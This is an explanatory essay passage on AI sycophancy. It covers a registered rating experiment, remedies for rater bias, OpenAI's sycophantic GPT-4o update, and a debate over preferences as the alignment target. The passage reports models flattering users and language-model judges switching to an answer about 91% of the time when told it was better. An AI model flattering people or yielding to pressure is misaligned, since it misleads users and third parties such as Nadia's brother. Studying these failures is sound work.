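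Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in which 800 people would answer 30 multiple-choice questions, see an AI answer to each and rate it. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. The AI's answers would vary separately in whether they were correct and whether they agreed with the person. If people who had already learned the correct answer still gave higher ratings to wrong answers that agreed with them, ignorance couldn't fully explain the ratings, and they would have to value the agreement itself.

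### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several ways to improve on a single quick judgement, and each deals with a different kind of error.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgements | Random error | Biases that raters share |
| Stated criteria | Raters using different standards | Poor criteria, or ones raters can't apply |
| Delayed ratings | False expectations about the outcome | Advice whose results stay unclear |
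| Expert raters | Mistakes about facts and quality | Experts' own tastes and blind spots |
| Written principles | Popular answers that break a rule | Gaps in the rules, and failure to check them |

Averaging ratings leaves a shared bias unchanged, but taking a majority vote can make it worse. If each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. But if each rater has a 60% chance of picking the flattering answer, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Repeated judgements are still useful for finding pairs of answers on which people contradict themselves, and developers could leave those pairs out or examine them more closely.

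Wu proposes asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. It carries a risk, since the jam experiment suggests that analysing reasons can distort people's judgements of taste. The risk is probably smaller when raters can check the criterion, such as whether a date is correct. A developer could ask separately whether an answer was accurate and whether it was pleasant, then decide how much each should count.

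Experts can check a tax calculation better than most users can, but they have no special knowledge of whether an answer comforted someone. OpenAI's experts were right to be uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but they had only a general impression to go on when the figures were favourable, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a launch over concerns like these even when users' ratings are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early, but volunteers may differ from other users.

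Written principles did not prevent the problem either. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out. A principle affects a chatbot only if developers train the chatbot to follow it and test whether it does. Language models can apply principles to far more answers than people can, but their judgments can be swayed. When Wu told 13 models that the answer they had rejected was much better, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

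### Whether preferences are the right target

A developer who follows a written principle even when users would prefer something else no longer treats users' preferences as the final test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper that Wu cites, argues that preferences should not be the final test, however well developers measure them.

They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. One rater may choose the answer that tells Nadia to apologise because it is honest, and another because it is short. The comparison records the same choice for both, so it doesn't capture what either cares about. Some values may also have no common scale. A person may be unable to rank an honest answer against a kind one and still not think they are equally good, but a reward model has to give each a number.

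They also argue that rational choice theory can't tell us which preferences are acceptable. Someone can consistently want flattery, even after reflection, but that doesn't make flattery good advice. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Similarly, we expect doctors not to prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because a patient would be more satisfied.

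A defender of preferences can reply that this objection applies mainly to crude measures of them. People also have preferences about what kind of adviser to have. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Nadia might enjoy being told she was right and still, on reflection, want a chatbot that would tell her when she was wrong. A developer who followed that general preference instead of her rating of one answer would still be using preferences as the target.

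Defenders can also ask who would set the standards. If people negotiate them, they will still be expressing preferences, this time about the rules. If the company writes them alone, users may lose what influence they have. Critics can answer that negotiation involves giving reasons as well as counting preferences, and that people often accept a rule that will sometimes go against them. But this depends on a fair process that includes the people affected.

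The two sides could agree on much in practice, since neither has to accept a thumbs-up as proof of a good answer. They differ most clearly over whether to flatter someone who understands the risks and still wants it. If only that person is affected, a defender of preferences has a strong case for providing the flattery. It's harder to defend in Nadia's case, because the advice also affects her brother, who has no part in rating it.
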